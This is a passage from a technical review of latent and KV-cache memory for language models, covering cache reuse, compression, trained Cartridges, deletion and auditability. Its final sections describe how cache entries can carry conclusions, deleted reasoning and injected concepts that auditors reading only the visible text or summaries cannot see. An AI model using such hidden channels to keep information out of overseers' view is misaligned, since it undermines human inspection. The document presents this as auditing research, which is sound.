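| Shkolnikov | Gemma 3 12B, M4 Pro laptop | 32,000 | 172 s | 1.8 s |
| Schelpe | Gemma 4 12B, H100 GPU | 16,000 | 0.76 s | 0.27 s |
| Schelpe | Gemma 4 31B, H100 GPU | 16,000 | 1.48 s | 0.35 s |

(The times from Chan and colleagues are for generating a whole answer, so they are not directly comparable with the others.)

The caches took up 1.86 TB for the smaller model and 6.25 TB for the larger. The text would need about 225 MB at 4.5 bytes per token. The smaller model's caches would have been over four times larger if most of its layers did not limit attention to a window of about 1,000 tokens.

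Schelpe calls the result a 50-million-token window, but the model never had more than one block available at a time. The experiment also paired each question with the block that contained the answer, so it did not test whether the system could find the right block. Trying all 3,125 blocks in turn would take about 14 minutes per question at the smaller model's restoring speed, and the system would still have to choose among the answers.

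### A design for a year of conversations

Kfir and Kfir's KV-LTM would find old information by running the question against every saved session. Each session's record contains the transcript, the cache, integrity hashes for both, and details such as the date and model version. When a session ends, the system saves the existing cache if it is compatible with the memory model. If a different model handled the conversation, the memory model prefills the transcript to create one.

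To answer a question such as "what did we decide about the holiday?", the system loads a copy of each session's cache and appends the question. It instructs the model to answer only from that session, to quote dated evidence, and to abstain if the session does not support an answer. The system then discards the copy, so questions never change the stored cache. Finally, a model combines the short answers from the sessions. It is not allowed to simply choose the most common answer, since a user might have mentioned an old address ten times and the new one once. With each final answer, the system also reports how many sessions it read from caches, how many it read from text and how many it could not read.

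When the disk fills up, the system can delete old caches without losing the conversations, because it can fall back on the transcripts. Kfir and Kfir calculate that 512 GB would hold about four months of caches for Llama-3.1-8B, or 18 months for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

For the models with ordinary attention or compressed keys and values, saved caches would take up an estimated 0.34 to 3.6 TB per user per year, compared with 49 MB for the text. This assumes that 30,000 tokens a day pass through the assistant, or about 35% of everything a person says, hears, reads and writes. An occasional user would need far less storage.

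Reading every session takes a lot of storage and computation, even over short periods. Kfir and Kfir work through an example with 300 sessions of 2,000 tokens, or about 20 days of use. The Llama-3.1-8B caches total 79 GB, which would take about 16 seconds to load at 5 GB per second. If the model writes 64 tokens per session, it must produce 19,200 tokens before the final step. At 30 tokens per second, this would take over ten minutes one session at a time, or about two seconds if the hardware could run all 300 at once, each at that speed.

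Kfir and Kfir include an option to narrow down the sessions with a text search first, but the search might miss the relevant one. All these numbers come from a cost model, since they have not built the storage system or measured its accuracy.

### Whether complete records improve answers

Kfir and Kfir base their case for storing so much on evidence that notes and summaries lose content. The most controlled experiment they cite, T. An's *Fidelity Before Structure*, varied only what the system stored and kept the model, search method and grading the same. The system answered 67.4% of 500 LongMemEval questions correctly when it stored original passages from the conversations, and 45.4% when it stored facts that a model had extracted from them. On LoCoMo, another set of conversation questions, the scores were 43.9% and 28.0%.

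A summary can drop a small word that matters. In An's example, a summary shortened a programmer's instruction from "use type hints everywhere" to "use type hints". In a test with planted details of this kind, a system that repeatedly summarized the conversation reproduced 14% of them exactly, while one that searched the original text reproduced 89.5%. Kfir and Kfir also cite a study in which condensing 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length made 60% of them impossible to recover.

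By contrast, LongMemEval found that extracted facts helped with questions that draw on several sessions, and Zep's retrieval system outscored full-history reading. In the Zep test, the model given the full history had to read about 115,000 tokens at once, whereas KV-LTM would read one short session at a time, so the result does not predict how KV-LTM would perform.

This evidence supports keeping the original text, at least as a backup for notes, but not necessarily keeping the cache. In An's test, the system that scored 89.5% searched ordinary text and needed no saved cache.

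### Joining caches from different texts

A question may require information from several sessions or documents, and joining their separately computed caches loses the connections between them. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two passages, one on Lionel Messi's World Cup goals and one on Cristiano Ronaldo's. A model correctly answered how many more goals Messi had scored when it processed both passages together. With separately computed caches, it produced a rambling response without the correct answer, even though the software had corrected the token positions.

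*Kamera* (2026) separates two effects. If the answer lies entirely in one passage, the model can still find it there, and by *Kamera*'s analysis nothing is lost. The loss is in what the second passage's entries would have absorbed from the first:

loss = KV(B after A) − KV(B alone)

where A and B are the two passages. In line with the theory, *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) finds that this difference first appears in the second layer and grows from layer to layer.

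CacheBlend repairs part of the loss by recomputing only some of the tokens, about 15% by default. It first recomputes all tokens at the start of the network and compares the results with the stored entries. In the following layers, it recomputes only the tokens that differed most, narrowing the selection as it goes. This works because most tokens depend little on the earlier passages.

Yao and colleagues tested CacheBlend on question answering and summarization, using three models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The first token arrived 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner than with a full prefill. On quality scores that run from 0 to 1, CacheBlend lost at most 0.01 to 0.03 against a full prefill, and it scored 0.15 to 0.35 higher than joining the caches without repair.

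Other systems repair different tokens. According to *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026), EPIC recomputes tokens at the beginning of each passage, while KVLink trains special tokens to connect the passages. *Kamera* argues that repairs at the boundaries cannot work in general, because the missing information belongs in entries throughout the passage.

Repairing only the passage that contains the answer can also be ineffective. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) replaced that passage's entries with the ones from a full prefill and left the earlier passages unrepaired. This helped significantly in only three settings, all with Mistral-7B. The new entries were correct, but the model had computed them from versions of the earlier passages that were no longer in the cache.

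CacheBlend's losses may not stay small for other kinds of input. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly used many short passages and fairly small models, none with more than 100 billion weights. Long personal conversations may also refer back to one another more often than separate documents do.

A memory system that joins caches in this way cannot guarantee that the model will respond as if it had read everything together. It also needs the original text, because the software cannot recompute a token without knowing what the token was. An operator who had kept only the caches could still join them, but could not recompute tokens to repair the result.

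### Choosing and updating memories

Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the KV Cache Live?*, describe the mechanism for storing caches outside the GPU as "largely solved" and consider it harder to decide which caches to keep in fast memory. In their simulations, keeping the most recently used entries moved the least data for chats, while keeping the most frequently used ones was better for agents and document questions. Trying to load entries before the server needed them was not worthwhile.

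Rules like these affect how quickly a server can deliver a cache, but they do not identify which of a user's old conversations mentions the holiday. To find that conversation, a system needs a text search or some other index, and the conversations it retrieves limit how good its answers can be.

Adding to a saved cache is straightforward. Shkolnikov ran a five-phase story with four agents and let the permanent agents' caches grow from one phase to the next. With Gemma, this took 23% less total time than clearing the caches between phases.

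Changing what a cache already contains is harder, because the model has to redo the prefill for everything after the change. Suppose a user says in March that they are vegetarian and in June that they have started eating fish. The March cache still matches the March conversation, but a system that loads only that cache will base its restaurant suggestions on the old diet. KV-LTM relies on its final step to account for the later date.

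Document caches go out of date in the same way. *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* (2025) warns that updates to a document collection don't reach the model until the operator rebuilds the cache, and recommends ordinary retrieval for information that changes often. Chan and colleagues tested only fixed documents, and none of Schelpe's planted facts changed during the test.

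## Experiments with compressed and trained latent memory

For Llama-3.1-8B, the exact cache of a 100,000-token document takes about 13 GB. Researchers have tried to reduce the storage and computation that latent memory needs, either by condensing text into fewer vectors or by training a small cache to replace a large one. Some of these methods work well, but the vectors are no longer a plain copy of what the model computed while reading, so their contents are harder to correct, delete or check.

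### Early systems

Memorizing Transformers, from 2022, stored the exact keys and values of text that no longer fit in the model's input, with a separate entry for each token. The model looked up the closest matches as it generated text. AutoCompressor, a model from 2023, learned to condense each segment of a long text into a few summary vectors, which it then read in place of the segment.

Memory³ (2024) applied the idea of stored keys and values to a fixed library of about 110 million reference passages. It computed the keys and values in advance, kept only a small part of them, and inserted the relevant ones while the model generated its answer. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory and other agent components, places Memory³ between text search and changed weights in the computation needed to read and write information.

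MemoryLLM, also from 2024, tried to build a memory that updates itself. It gives every layer of the model a fixed pool of vectors called memory tokens, about a billion numbers in total. When a new passage arrives, the model processes it together with the most recent memory tokens and produces K new ones per layer. It then deletes K randomly chosen old ones to make room. In a pool of N tokens, the share of a passage's memory tokens that survives n later updates is on average

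(1 − K/N)ⁿ

In the version of MemoryLLM built on Llama-3.1-8B, each update deletes 256 of the 12,800 memory tokens in each layer, or 2%. About 36% of a passage's memory tokens remain after 50 updates, and only 5% after 150. *M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) reports that MemoryLLM has trouble recalling anything from more than 20,000 tokens back.

### Keeping what the pool discards

M+ saves the memory tokens that MemoryLLM would delete. It keeps a pool of 10,240 memory tokens per layer on the GPU and moves tokens dropped from the pool to a long-term store in the computer's main memory. The store holds up to 150,000 memory tokens per layer. M+ condenses every 512 tokens of text into 256 memory tokens, so the store has room for about 300,000 tokens of text. When the store is full, M+ deletes the oldest entries.

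To answer a question, M+ retrieves 2,560 memory tokens per layer from the long-term store, sorts them by age and places them beside the pool. Its retriever has two small networks, one that converts the question's internal vectors into much shorter vectors and one that does the same for the stored memory tokens. The retriever picks the tokens whose short vectors best match the question's.

Wang and colleagues trained the retriever by splitting documents into chunks and storing all but the last. The retriever had to give high scores to memory tokens from the same document as the last chunk and low scores to all others:

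loss = −log p₊ − log(1 − p₋)

where p₊ is the score for tokens from the same document and p₋ the score for the others. This teaches the retriever to recognise related text, which is not quite the same as finding the passage that answers a question.

Wang and colleagues built M+ on Llama-3.1-8B. The first stage of training took four weeks on eight A100 GPUs, and the second took about a week. They tested M+ on 351 questions about books averaging 192,000 tokens, and on a multiple-choice test about the events in five of those books. M+ scored higher than three alternatives: Llama-3.1-8B limited to 16,000 tokens, the same model with a method that selects 16,000 cache entries out of 32,000, and a smaller Llama model that could read 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B can also read 128,000 tokens, but they limited it because they lacked the resources to train M+ at that length. The tests therefore do not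 show how M+ compares with Llama-3.1-8B when that model reads as much of each book as it can.

In tests of individual facts, M+ extended recall from under 20,000 tokens to over 160,000. It needed nearly the same amount of GPU memory as MemoryLLM, about 21 GB.

### Why stored passages become hard to use

Yan and colleagues studied what happens to such memories as they fill up. They first tested a simple version in which Llama-3.1-8B reads each passage separately and adds the hidden states of every layer to those already stored. The passages, each up to 512 tokens long, came from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions paired with texts that answer them. After each new passage, they asked the model about the first one.

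Accuracy fell from 73.2% with one stored passage to 9.4% with 20, which was lower than the 14.6% the model scored with no memory.

Part of the problem is that, as with joined caches, most passages end up at different positions from those where the model read them. When the model read the same passages as ordinary text with correct positions, its accuracy stayed much more stable. Irrelevant passages also draw attention away from the relevant one.

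Yan and colleagues' method, MemDefrag, addresses both problems without any training. It relies on their finding that, in a model's middle layers, the last token of the question usually attends most to the stored passage that contains the answer. They measured this by averaging the attention over each passage's tokens. In layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the passage with the answer ranked first among 20 in 85.6% of cases and in the top three in 95.7%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

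MemDefrag ranks the stored passages by this measure, selects the top few for the current question and places the most relevant one closest to the question. The other passages stay in storage for later questions. When the memory exceeds 12,800 tokens, MemDefrag shortens every passage by removing the tokens that the model could most easily predict from the preceding text. It would usually remove a word such as "the" sooner than a name or date.

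Yan and colleagues compared MemDefrag with MemoryLLM and M+, all built on Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 groups of passages. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly, with MemDefrag keeping only the top passage:

| Method | After 10 updates | After 30 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM | 23.4 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| M+ | 26.2 | 21.0 | 17.6 |
| MemDefrag | 66.0 | 63.2 | 43.0 |

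MemDefrag's accuracy drops mainly after its memory fills up at around 26 passages. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, its best setting scored 27.2% after 50 updates, against 20.2% for M+ and 7.4% with no memory. Its advantage over M+ was much smaller on questions about long documents. On HotPotQA, for example, MemDefrag found 39.0% of the answers and M+ found 38.0%.

Fifty passages of 512 tokens total 25,600 tokens, far fewer than the 160,000 over which Wang and colleagues report that M+ retains knowledge. Both results can be correct, because a system may recall a few facts from very far back while failing most questions about recent ones. For an assistant, the share of questions it answers matters at least as much as how far back it can recall something.

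MemDefrag and M+ both limit how much stored material the model has to use for each answer, but neither saves storage compared with an exact KV cache. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, while a token's keys and values total 2,048. MemDefrag keeps one hidden state per token, so its memory is twice the size of an exact cache until it starts to remove tokens. M+ keeps one for every two tokens, so its memory is the same size as an exact cache. Its full long-term store would take up about 39 GB at 16 bits per number.

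### Training a small cache for one body of text

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cartridge, a short KV cache whose keys and values come from training instead of prefill. It is much smaller than an exact cache. The operator chooses its length, for instance the space that 2,000 tokens would normally take up. Training then adjusts the keys and values, but not the model's weights, until the model answers questions as though it had the whole text in its input.

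Eyuboglu and colleagues first tried training the cache to predict the text word by word. The resulting caches reproduced the text perfectly at 1/107 of the size of the exact cache, but the model answered other kinds of questions poorly when using them. A very small cache can therefore contain a document word for word, which also matters for privacy.

The solution, called self-study, has two steps. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) describes the first as dividing up the text and having the model quiz itself on the contents. The software gives the model one part at a time, with prompts that ask for different kinds of questions, and saves the resulting conversations. The full text can therefore be longer than the model's maximum input.

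In the second step, the software runs two copies of the model on each conversation. The "teacher" has the relevant part of the text in its input, and the "student" has only the Cartridge. For every token in the conversation, each copy gives a probability for every possible next token. Training changes the Cartridge to reduce

KL( P(next token | text, conversation) ‖ P_Z(next token | conversation) )

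where Z is the Cartridge and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the second set of probabilities differs from the first. The student thus learns to match the teacher's full range of likely continuations, which worked better than learning only the words of the conversation.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method with Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. On average across their benchmarks, Cartridges matched the answer quality of the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. A server handling many users with different texts could generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Earlier methods that shortened the text or dropped cache entries lost quality quickly once they cut memory use by more than half.

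One benchmark tests whether a model can translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook. Llama-3.1-8B can't read the whole book at once. The benchmark scores translations with chrF, which measures how closely they match a reference. The model scored 11 points higher with a Cartridge trained on the whole book than when it read only the first 130,000 tokens. With the Cartridge, it did about as well as when it read a selection of the most useful passages.

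At the average saving, a 100,000-token text would need a Cartridge of about 340 MB for Llama-3.1-8B. That is manageable, although the text itself takes up only about 450 KB. The operator also has to generate the conversations and train the Cartridge before anyone can use it. That work is easier to justify for a company handbook that thousands of employees consult than for one person's conversation.

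A Cartridge needs more training when its text changes. An operator could instead train a separate Cartridge for each new document and load several together, which Eyuboglu and colleagues found can work. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the approach to large document collections and describes Cartridges as 10 to 100 times smaller than the contexts they encode.

The self-study questions influence what the Cartridge retains. If no question covers a detail in a footnote, training does little to preserve it. A user who later asks about the footnote may get a fluent but wrong answer, and nothing in the file marks the detail as missing.

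### Vectors that turn back into text

*NextMem* tries to avoid such losses by training a model to reconstruct the original text from a few vectors. The main version uses Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and turns each passage of about 128 tokens into 15 vectors. Two small sets of additional weights switch the model between encoding and decoding.

To encode a passage, the model reads it and then a marker, and saves the last hidden state as the first vector. It adds this vector to its input, computes the next one, and continues until it has 15. To decode, the model reads the 15 vectors and writes out the passage.

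The decoder first learns to copy ordinary text. The software then replaces the first block of each passage with one vector, then the first two blocks with two vectors, and so on. The decoder stays fixed, so the encoder must learn to represent the missing words in a form the decoder can already use. Without this stage, reconstruction failed almost completely.

On an overlap score from 0 to 1, the reconstructions reached 0.98 for passages from HotPotQA, 0.94 for LongMemEval and 0.86 for RACE, a collection of English exam texts. ICAE, an earlier method that uses 128 vectors, scored 0.79, 0.70 and 0.61. A reconstruction that scores 0.94 can still contain a serious error, such as a wrong name or dose of medicine.

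The vectors were much less useful when the model had to answer questions from them directly. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the system received the relevant passages in different forms:

| Form of the passages | HotPotQA | SQuAD | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextMem vectors | 51.8 | 32.2 | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| Text decoded from NextMem vectors | 80.7 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
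| ICAE vectors | 85.7 | 77.8 | 54.1 | 49.7 |
| Original text | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.9 | 69.7 |

*NextMem* attributes the gap to a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and instruction following. The system has to turn its memories back into text before reading them, which takes more computation than keeping the text and produces worse answers.

The 15 vectors also take up more storage than the text. They need about 123 KB at 16 bits per number, or 35 KB in a 4-bit version that performs almost as well, while the passage is less than 1 KB as text. The vectors are still far smaller than a KV cache, which would need nearly 19 MB for the same passage.

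NextMem's vectors can also serve as a search index, so the system does not need a separate one. For LongMemEval questions, searching with these vectors placed a relevant passage in the top five results 82% of the time, compared with 90% for BGE, a model made for text search. The gap was much larger on LoCoMo, where NextMem scored 44% and BGE scored 80%.

### Compacting the same cache repeatedly

Most of these experiments compress each piece of text once, but an assistant with fixed space may have to compress its memory again whenever something new arrives. O'Neill (2026) tested what repeated compression does to medical records in *Repeated KV cache for long-running agents*. O'Neill works at Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure.

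The experiment used Attention Matching, a compaction method that takes only seconds. For every head in every layer, it works in three steps:

1. It selects the keys that received the most attention.
2. It gives each selected key an extra weight, so that the short cache attracts as much attention in total as the long one did.
3. It calculates new values that bring the output of attention as close as possible to the original output for a set of sample queries.

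O'Neill used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and LongHealth, a benchmark with records for 20 fictional patients. Each patient has about 12,000 tokens of notes and 20 multiple-choice questions about details such as laboratory values and doses. Each run added five patients' records one at a time, and the software compacted the cache after each addition. O'Neill averaged the results over four groups, with 400 questions per step.

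With four patients in memory and space for 4,096 tokens, the cache was about one-twelfth of its full length. The accuracy depended on how the software had produced it:

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 81.3% |
| Compacted from the original text, each patient separately | 52.8% |
| Compacted from the original text, all patients together | 46.4% |
| Compacted again after each new patient, without rereading old text | 30.5% |

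Compaction itself accounts for the largest loss. Compacting an already compacted cache lowered the score by another 15.9 percentage points compared with starting again from the text. The resulting score was below the 34.0% that O'Neill reports without any records.

Errors accumulate because each round treats the previous round's output as correct. O'Neill gives a bound on the error after each round:

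e(r+1) ≤ A(r) · e(r) + η(r)

where e(r) is the existing error, η(r) is the new error from the current round, and A(r) is the factor by which the calculation can enlarge or reduce the old error. Suppose each round adds an error of 1. If A is 0.5, the bound rises to 1.5 after two rounds and never exceeds 2. If A is 1.5, it is 2.5 after two rounds and about 8 after four. According to O'Neill, a few heads with high values of A cause most of the damage.

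The software performed repeated compaction only on all patients' notes together, which often works worse than compacting each patient's notes separately. When O'Neill allowed 12,288 tokens for two patients, compacting their notes together from the original text gave 30.8%, and compacting them separately gave 79.3%. Notes about one patient rarely draw on notes about another, so a single calculation has trouble fitting both. Repeated compaction might do better if it were also done separately for each patient.

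O'Neill also compared compaction with written summaries. With five patients and 12,288 tokens of space, separate compaction from the text scored about 66% and summaries scored 30.4%. The summaries did worse than no records at all, although a 12,000-token summary should contain at least some useful facts. The summaries may have been unusually poor, or the model may have had trouble using them, so the gap is weaker evidence for latent memory than its size suggests.

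O'Neill recommends going back to the original text every few turns when the operator has the resources. This removes the accumulated error, but the operator must have kept the text.

### What an operator can still trace or delete

Unlike in an exact cache, where every entry belongs to a known token, an entry in a Cartridge need not correspond to any particular word, because training adjusts all the entries together to reproduce the model's behaviour. If a company discovers that a contract in the training text contains a customer's home address, it has to remove the address from the text and train a new Cartridge, because it cannot find and delete the address in the existing one.

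M+ computes each new group of memory tokens from the new passage and recent memory tokens, which contain information from earlier passages. Even if an operator recorded which memory tokens came from a passage and deleted all of them, later tokens could still contain traces of it.

A design can avoid this by processing each source separately. MemDefrag stores every passage without reference to the others, so deleting all of a passage's entries removes it completely. However, the stored passages then contain no connections to one another, as with caches that software computes separately and then joins. An investigator can also use MemDefrag's attention ranking as a clue to which passage the model used for an answer, although high attention does not prove that a passage caused the answer.

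*Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) extends MemoryLLM to let users specify in ordinary language what the system should learn from a document. The long-term version groups stored memory tokens by source document and retrieves them by document, so users can tell which documents the system consulted, but not which sentences in them mattered.

*NextMem* offers some evidence that tracing could go further. One experiment changed the names in an eight-sentence paragraph, one sentence at a time, and measured which vectors changed. Early sentences mainly affected early vectors, and late sentences affected late ones. *NextMem* describes this order as crucial for precise editing, but the experiment did not test whether editing the vectors could change one fact and leave the rest intact.

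| Memory | What an entry corresponds to | How to remove a passage | What a change of model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cache | One token | Delete it from the text and prefill everything after it | Prefill the text again |
| MemDefrag | One token in a separate passage | Delete the passage's entries | Read the passages again |
| M+ | Part of a condensed passage, computed together with earlier memory | Rebuild the memory without the passage | Train the new model, then read the text again |
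| NextMem | Roughly one stretch of a passage | Delete the passage's 15 vectors | Train a new encoder and decoder, then encode the passages again |
| Cartridge | No particular token | Train again on the edited text | Train again with the new model |
| Repeatedly compacted cache | An original key with a newly calculated value | Start again from the edited text | Start again from the text |

When the model changes, every method in the table except NextMem needs the original text to rebuild its memory. NextMem could use the old model to turn its vectors back into text, though any decoding errors would carry over. Rebuilding an exact cache takes only a prefill, whereas M+ would first need weeks of training, and every Cartridge would need its own training run.

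### Whether trained vectors are latent or parametric memory

Surveys disagree about how to classify some of these systems. Han and colleagues, who use the term "parametric" broadly, put both MemoryLLM and Memory³ in that category. Yang and colleagues call MemoryLLM and M+ parametric but Memory³ latent. The M+ and MemDefrag papers describe MemoryLLM as latent memory.

Yang and colleagues define latent memory as information in the model's internal states, and parametric memory as information in the parameters of a dedicated memory module. MemoryLLM's pool fits both definitions. It resembles a set of weights because it is a permanent component with a billion adjustable numbers. But those numbers are hidden states, and the model updates them by reading text, without the training calculation that normally changes weights.

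A Cartridge is just as hard to classify. Eyuboglu and colleagues call it both a KV cache and a small set of parameters. Training produces its values, as it does weights, but the serving software loads them like any other cache.

An operator can delete a user's whole Cartridge or memory pool as easily as it can delete a cache file, but finding or removing a single fact inside it is difficult, as it is in a model's weights.

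### The case for keeping text

*Beyond Memory Construction* argues that text is the natural choice for an assistant's memory of long conversations, because such a memory must be explicit and easy to update. It considers latent and parametric methods less suitable because they are hard to update, control and interpret. This is a judgement about earlier work, since the paper's own experiments compare only text-based systems.

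Those experiments are still relevant because they show how well text can work as memory without summaries. The paper's system, Threader, keeps the original conversations, divides them by topic and searches them when the user asks a question. It scored 90.6% on LongMemEval with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writing the answers. The best competing system, which had a language model rewrite the conversations into structured memories, scored 84.8%, and Mem0, a widely used system of the same kind, scored 57.2%. Threader prepared 100,000 tokens of conversation in 18 seconds without calling a language model, while Mem0 took over 20 minutes.

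One argument for latent memory is that it keeps details that a summary drops. O'Neill's results suggest this, although the summaries were weak. The argument doesn't apply to Threader, which keeps every word. None of these latent systems has been compared with Threader on the same test, and in *NextMem*'s experiments the original text produced better answers than any compressed version.

Their other reply, that latent memory saves computation, is stronger. Threader's model must reread the retrieved passages for every question, while a model with a Cartridge can start answering at once. Yang and colleagues recommend latent and parametric memory for systems that often reuse the same history and spend much of their time rereading it. A textbook or a large codebase with many users fits that description well. One person's conversations fit it less well, because they change every day and only that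 person asks about them, so the computation spent on training serves fewer questions.

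## Experiments on what a cache holds beyond its visible text

An exact cache contains no information beyond its text, provided that the text includes everything the model read and nobody interfered with the computation. But a person who inspects a stored state may see much less than the full text, such as a summary or only the visible part of a conversation. Several experiments from 2026 measure what that person would miss. Others show that a model may claim to remember something that its cache does not contain.

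### Conclusions stored in later entries

Even a reader with the full text can't easily tell which cache entries hold which information. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule that they could cancel the order only if its status was "pending". After the prefill, Li replaced the keys and values of the status with those for a different status and left the rest of the cache unchanged. The models still decided according to the old status. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 the new one, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.03 after this replacement, and 1 when Li also recomputed everything that came after the status.

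By the end of the prefill, the model has already worked out what to do about the order, and the result is in the entries of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. When Li copied the eight most influential of these entries from a cache with the other status, the decision moved 74–79% of the way. Eight random entries moved it by 3.5% at most. To check that the entries held a conclusion and not just a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. The later entries carried the reversed decision almost perfectly, while the entries of the changed word carried none of it. (When an 8-billion-weight model reasoned in writing before deciding, it went back to the status itself, and replacing that one field was enough.)

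The entry for a full stop can therefore contain a decision about an order. An auditor with the whole text can still see the rule and the status that led to the decision. If software deletes part of the text but keeps entries that the model computed from it, the auditor may no longer be able to see what led to the decision.

### Summaries that carry traces of deleted reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the cache grows with every token. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft method for keeping the cache small. The model divides its reasoning into blocks and, after each one, writes a short summary, called a memento, of the results and formulas it will need later. The software then deletes the block's keys and values, and the model continues with only the problem, the earlier summaries and its current block.

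Kontonis and colleagues taught models to do this with 31,000 examples of reasoning that another model had summarized block by block. In the full collection, the average block has about 1,150 tokens and the average summary has 194. The models could attend to everything during the first stage of training, but in the second they lost access to each block as soon as they finished summarizing it.

The method reduced the peak size of the cache by a factor of two to three for Qwen3 models and Microsoft's Phi-4. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's cache peaked at 1.0 GB instead of 2.6 GB. The model solved 57.3% of the problems, compared with 64.7% for a version trained on the same reasoning without summaries. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, closed that gap but raised the peak to 1.45 GB. The reduction was much smaller for Olmo-3-7B, because 24 of its 32 layers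 already keep only the latest 4,096 tokens.

Kontonis and colleagues point out that the summaries are ordinary language, so the compressed reasoning remains readable. But the model writes each summary while it can still attend to the block, so the summary's keys and values depend on the block as well as on the summary's words.

One experiment tested whether a summary's cache entries hold useful information from the deleted block beyond the summary's text. The same trained Qwen3-8B solved the 30 problems of AIME 2024 in two ways. In the normal way, the software deleted each finished block from the cache and kept the summary's entries. In the other, the model still wrote each summary with the block in view, but the software then discarded the whole cache and recomputed it from only the problem and the summaries. The recomputed entries came from the same summary text but had never drawn on the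 blocks. Accuracy was 66.1% with the original entries and 50.8% with the recomputed ones.

That difference of 15 percentage points may overstate how much information the entries carried. The model had trained only on summaries computed with the block in view, so the recomputed entries were also unfamiliar. A model trained with recomputed summaries might learn to put more information into the words and lose less. The test is also small, with eight attempts per problem for the recomputed version.

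A second experiment shows more directly that deleted text leaves traces. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real chain of reasoning, and the summaries did not mention it. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the digits from a summary's keys and values. No passcode appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing passcodes. Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

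| Summary that the probe read | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The one before the passcode's block | 10% | 10% |
| The one for the passcode's block | 65% | 71% |
| The next one, computed after the block's deletion | 27% | 23% |

These figures are for single digits. If errors on different digits were independent, the probe would recover the whole passcode from Qwen3-8B about 12% of the time from the block's own summary and about 0.1% of the time from the next one. The second channel is weak for a detail of this kind, but some information did reach the next summary through the earlier summary's entries, even though the next summary never had access to the block. *Memento*, a companion article by Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, adds that the leakage fades with distance but was still detectable seven blocks later in a small four-layer model trained on artificial data.

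The deleted token in the earlier arithmetic example had the same effect, but here the effect is large enough to change how many problems a model solves. Someone who reads only the summaries sees complete sentences and no sign that anything else affects the model. An operator could keep the deleted blocks as text so that an auditor can see everything the model drew on. Rebuilding the cache from the summaries would also make the text a full record, but doing so lowered accuracy considerably in this test. Memento works within a single answer, but if an operator saved its cache, the traces would persist into later sessions.

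### A concept injected into the cache

In Memento, the extra information began as text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) put information that had never been in the conversation into the cache of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers.

To represent a concept such as cats, they compared the model's internal vectors for "Please talk about cats" with those for "Please talk about anything", and extracted the main direction in which they differed. Each trial then had four steps:

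1. The software added the concept's vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply.
2. It stopped adding the vector and kept the cache from the first turn.
3. A second user message asked whether the model detected an injected thought.
4. The software began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

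The text was identical with and without the injection, and the model wrote nothing while the injection was active. Any difference in the answer therefore had to come through the cached keys and values.

With no explanation, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. In another version, the first message included a document explaining how a cache carries earlier states forward and the abstract of a study in which Anthropic's models had detected injected concepts. The injection then raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%, averaged over nine concepts.

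To check whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked unrelated questions after the same injections. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points for factual questions with clear answers, and by up to 8 points for matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. It changed by up to 25.8 points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several prompts, this change was larger than the change for the question about injection, which makes these questions a less reassuring control. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

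The best evidence that the cache held a particular concept comes from a test in which the model had to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine. Perfect identification would yield log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information. The test yielded 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

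The researchers obtained these predictions with a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer's vectors to convert them into word probabilities. With the same technique, they found that the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore underestimate how much of the injection remains in the model.

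The result is weaker as evidence of introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use "introspection" to mean an accurate report that an internal state causes and that outsiders could not make without special access. They do not claim that the model monitors its own thinking. The model did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights, so it apparently could not tell what had happened to it. Its success also depended heavily on the prompt. Averaged over trials with and without an injection, it scored between 42% and 70% when the prompt described the intervention correctly, where chance is 50%. It scored highest, at 84%, when the prompt gave meaningless filler text and then a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer that question correctly because the concept was affecting its words, without recognizing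 any interference.

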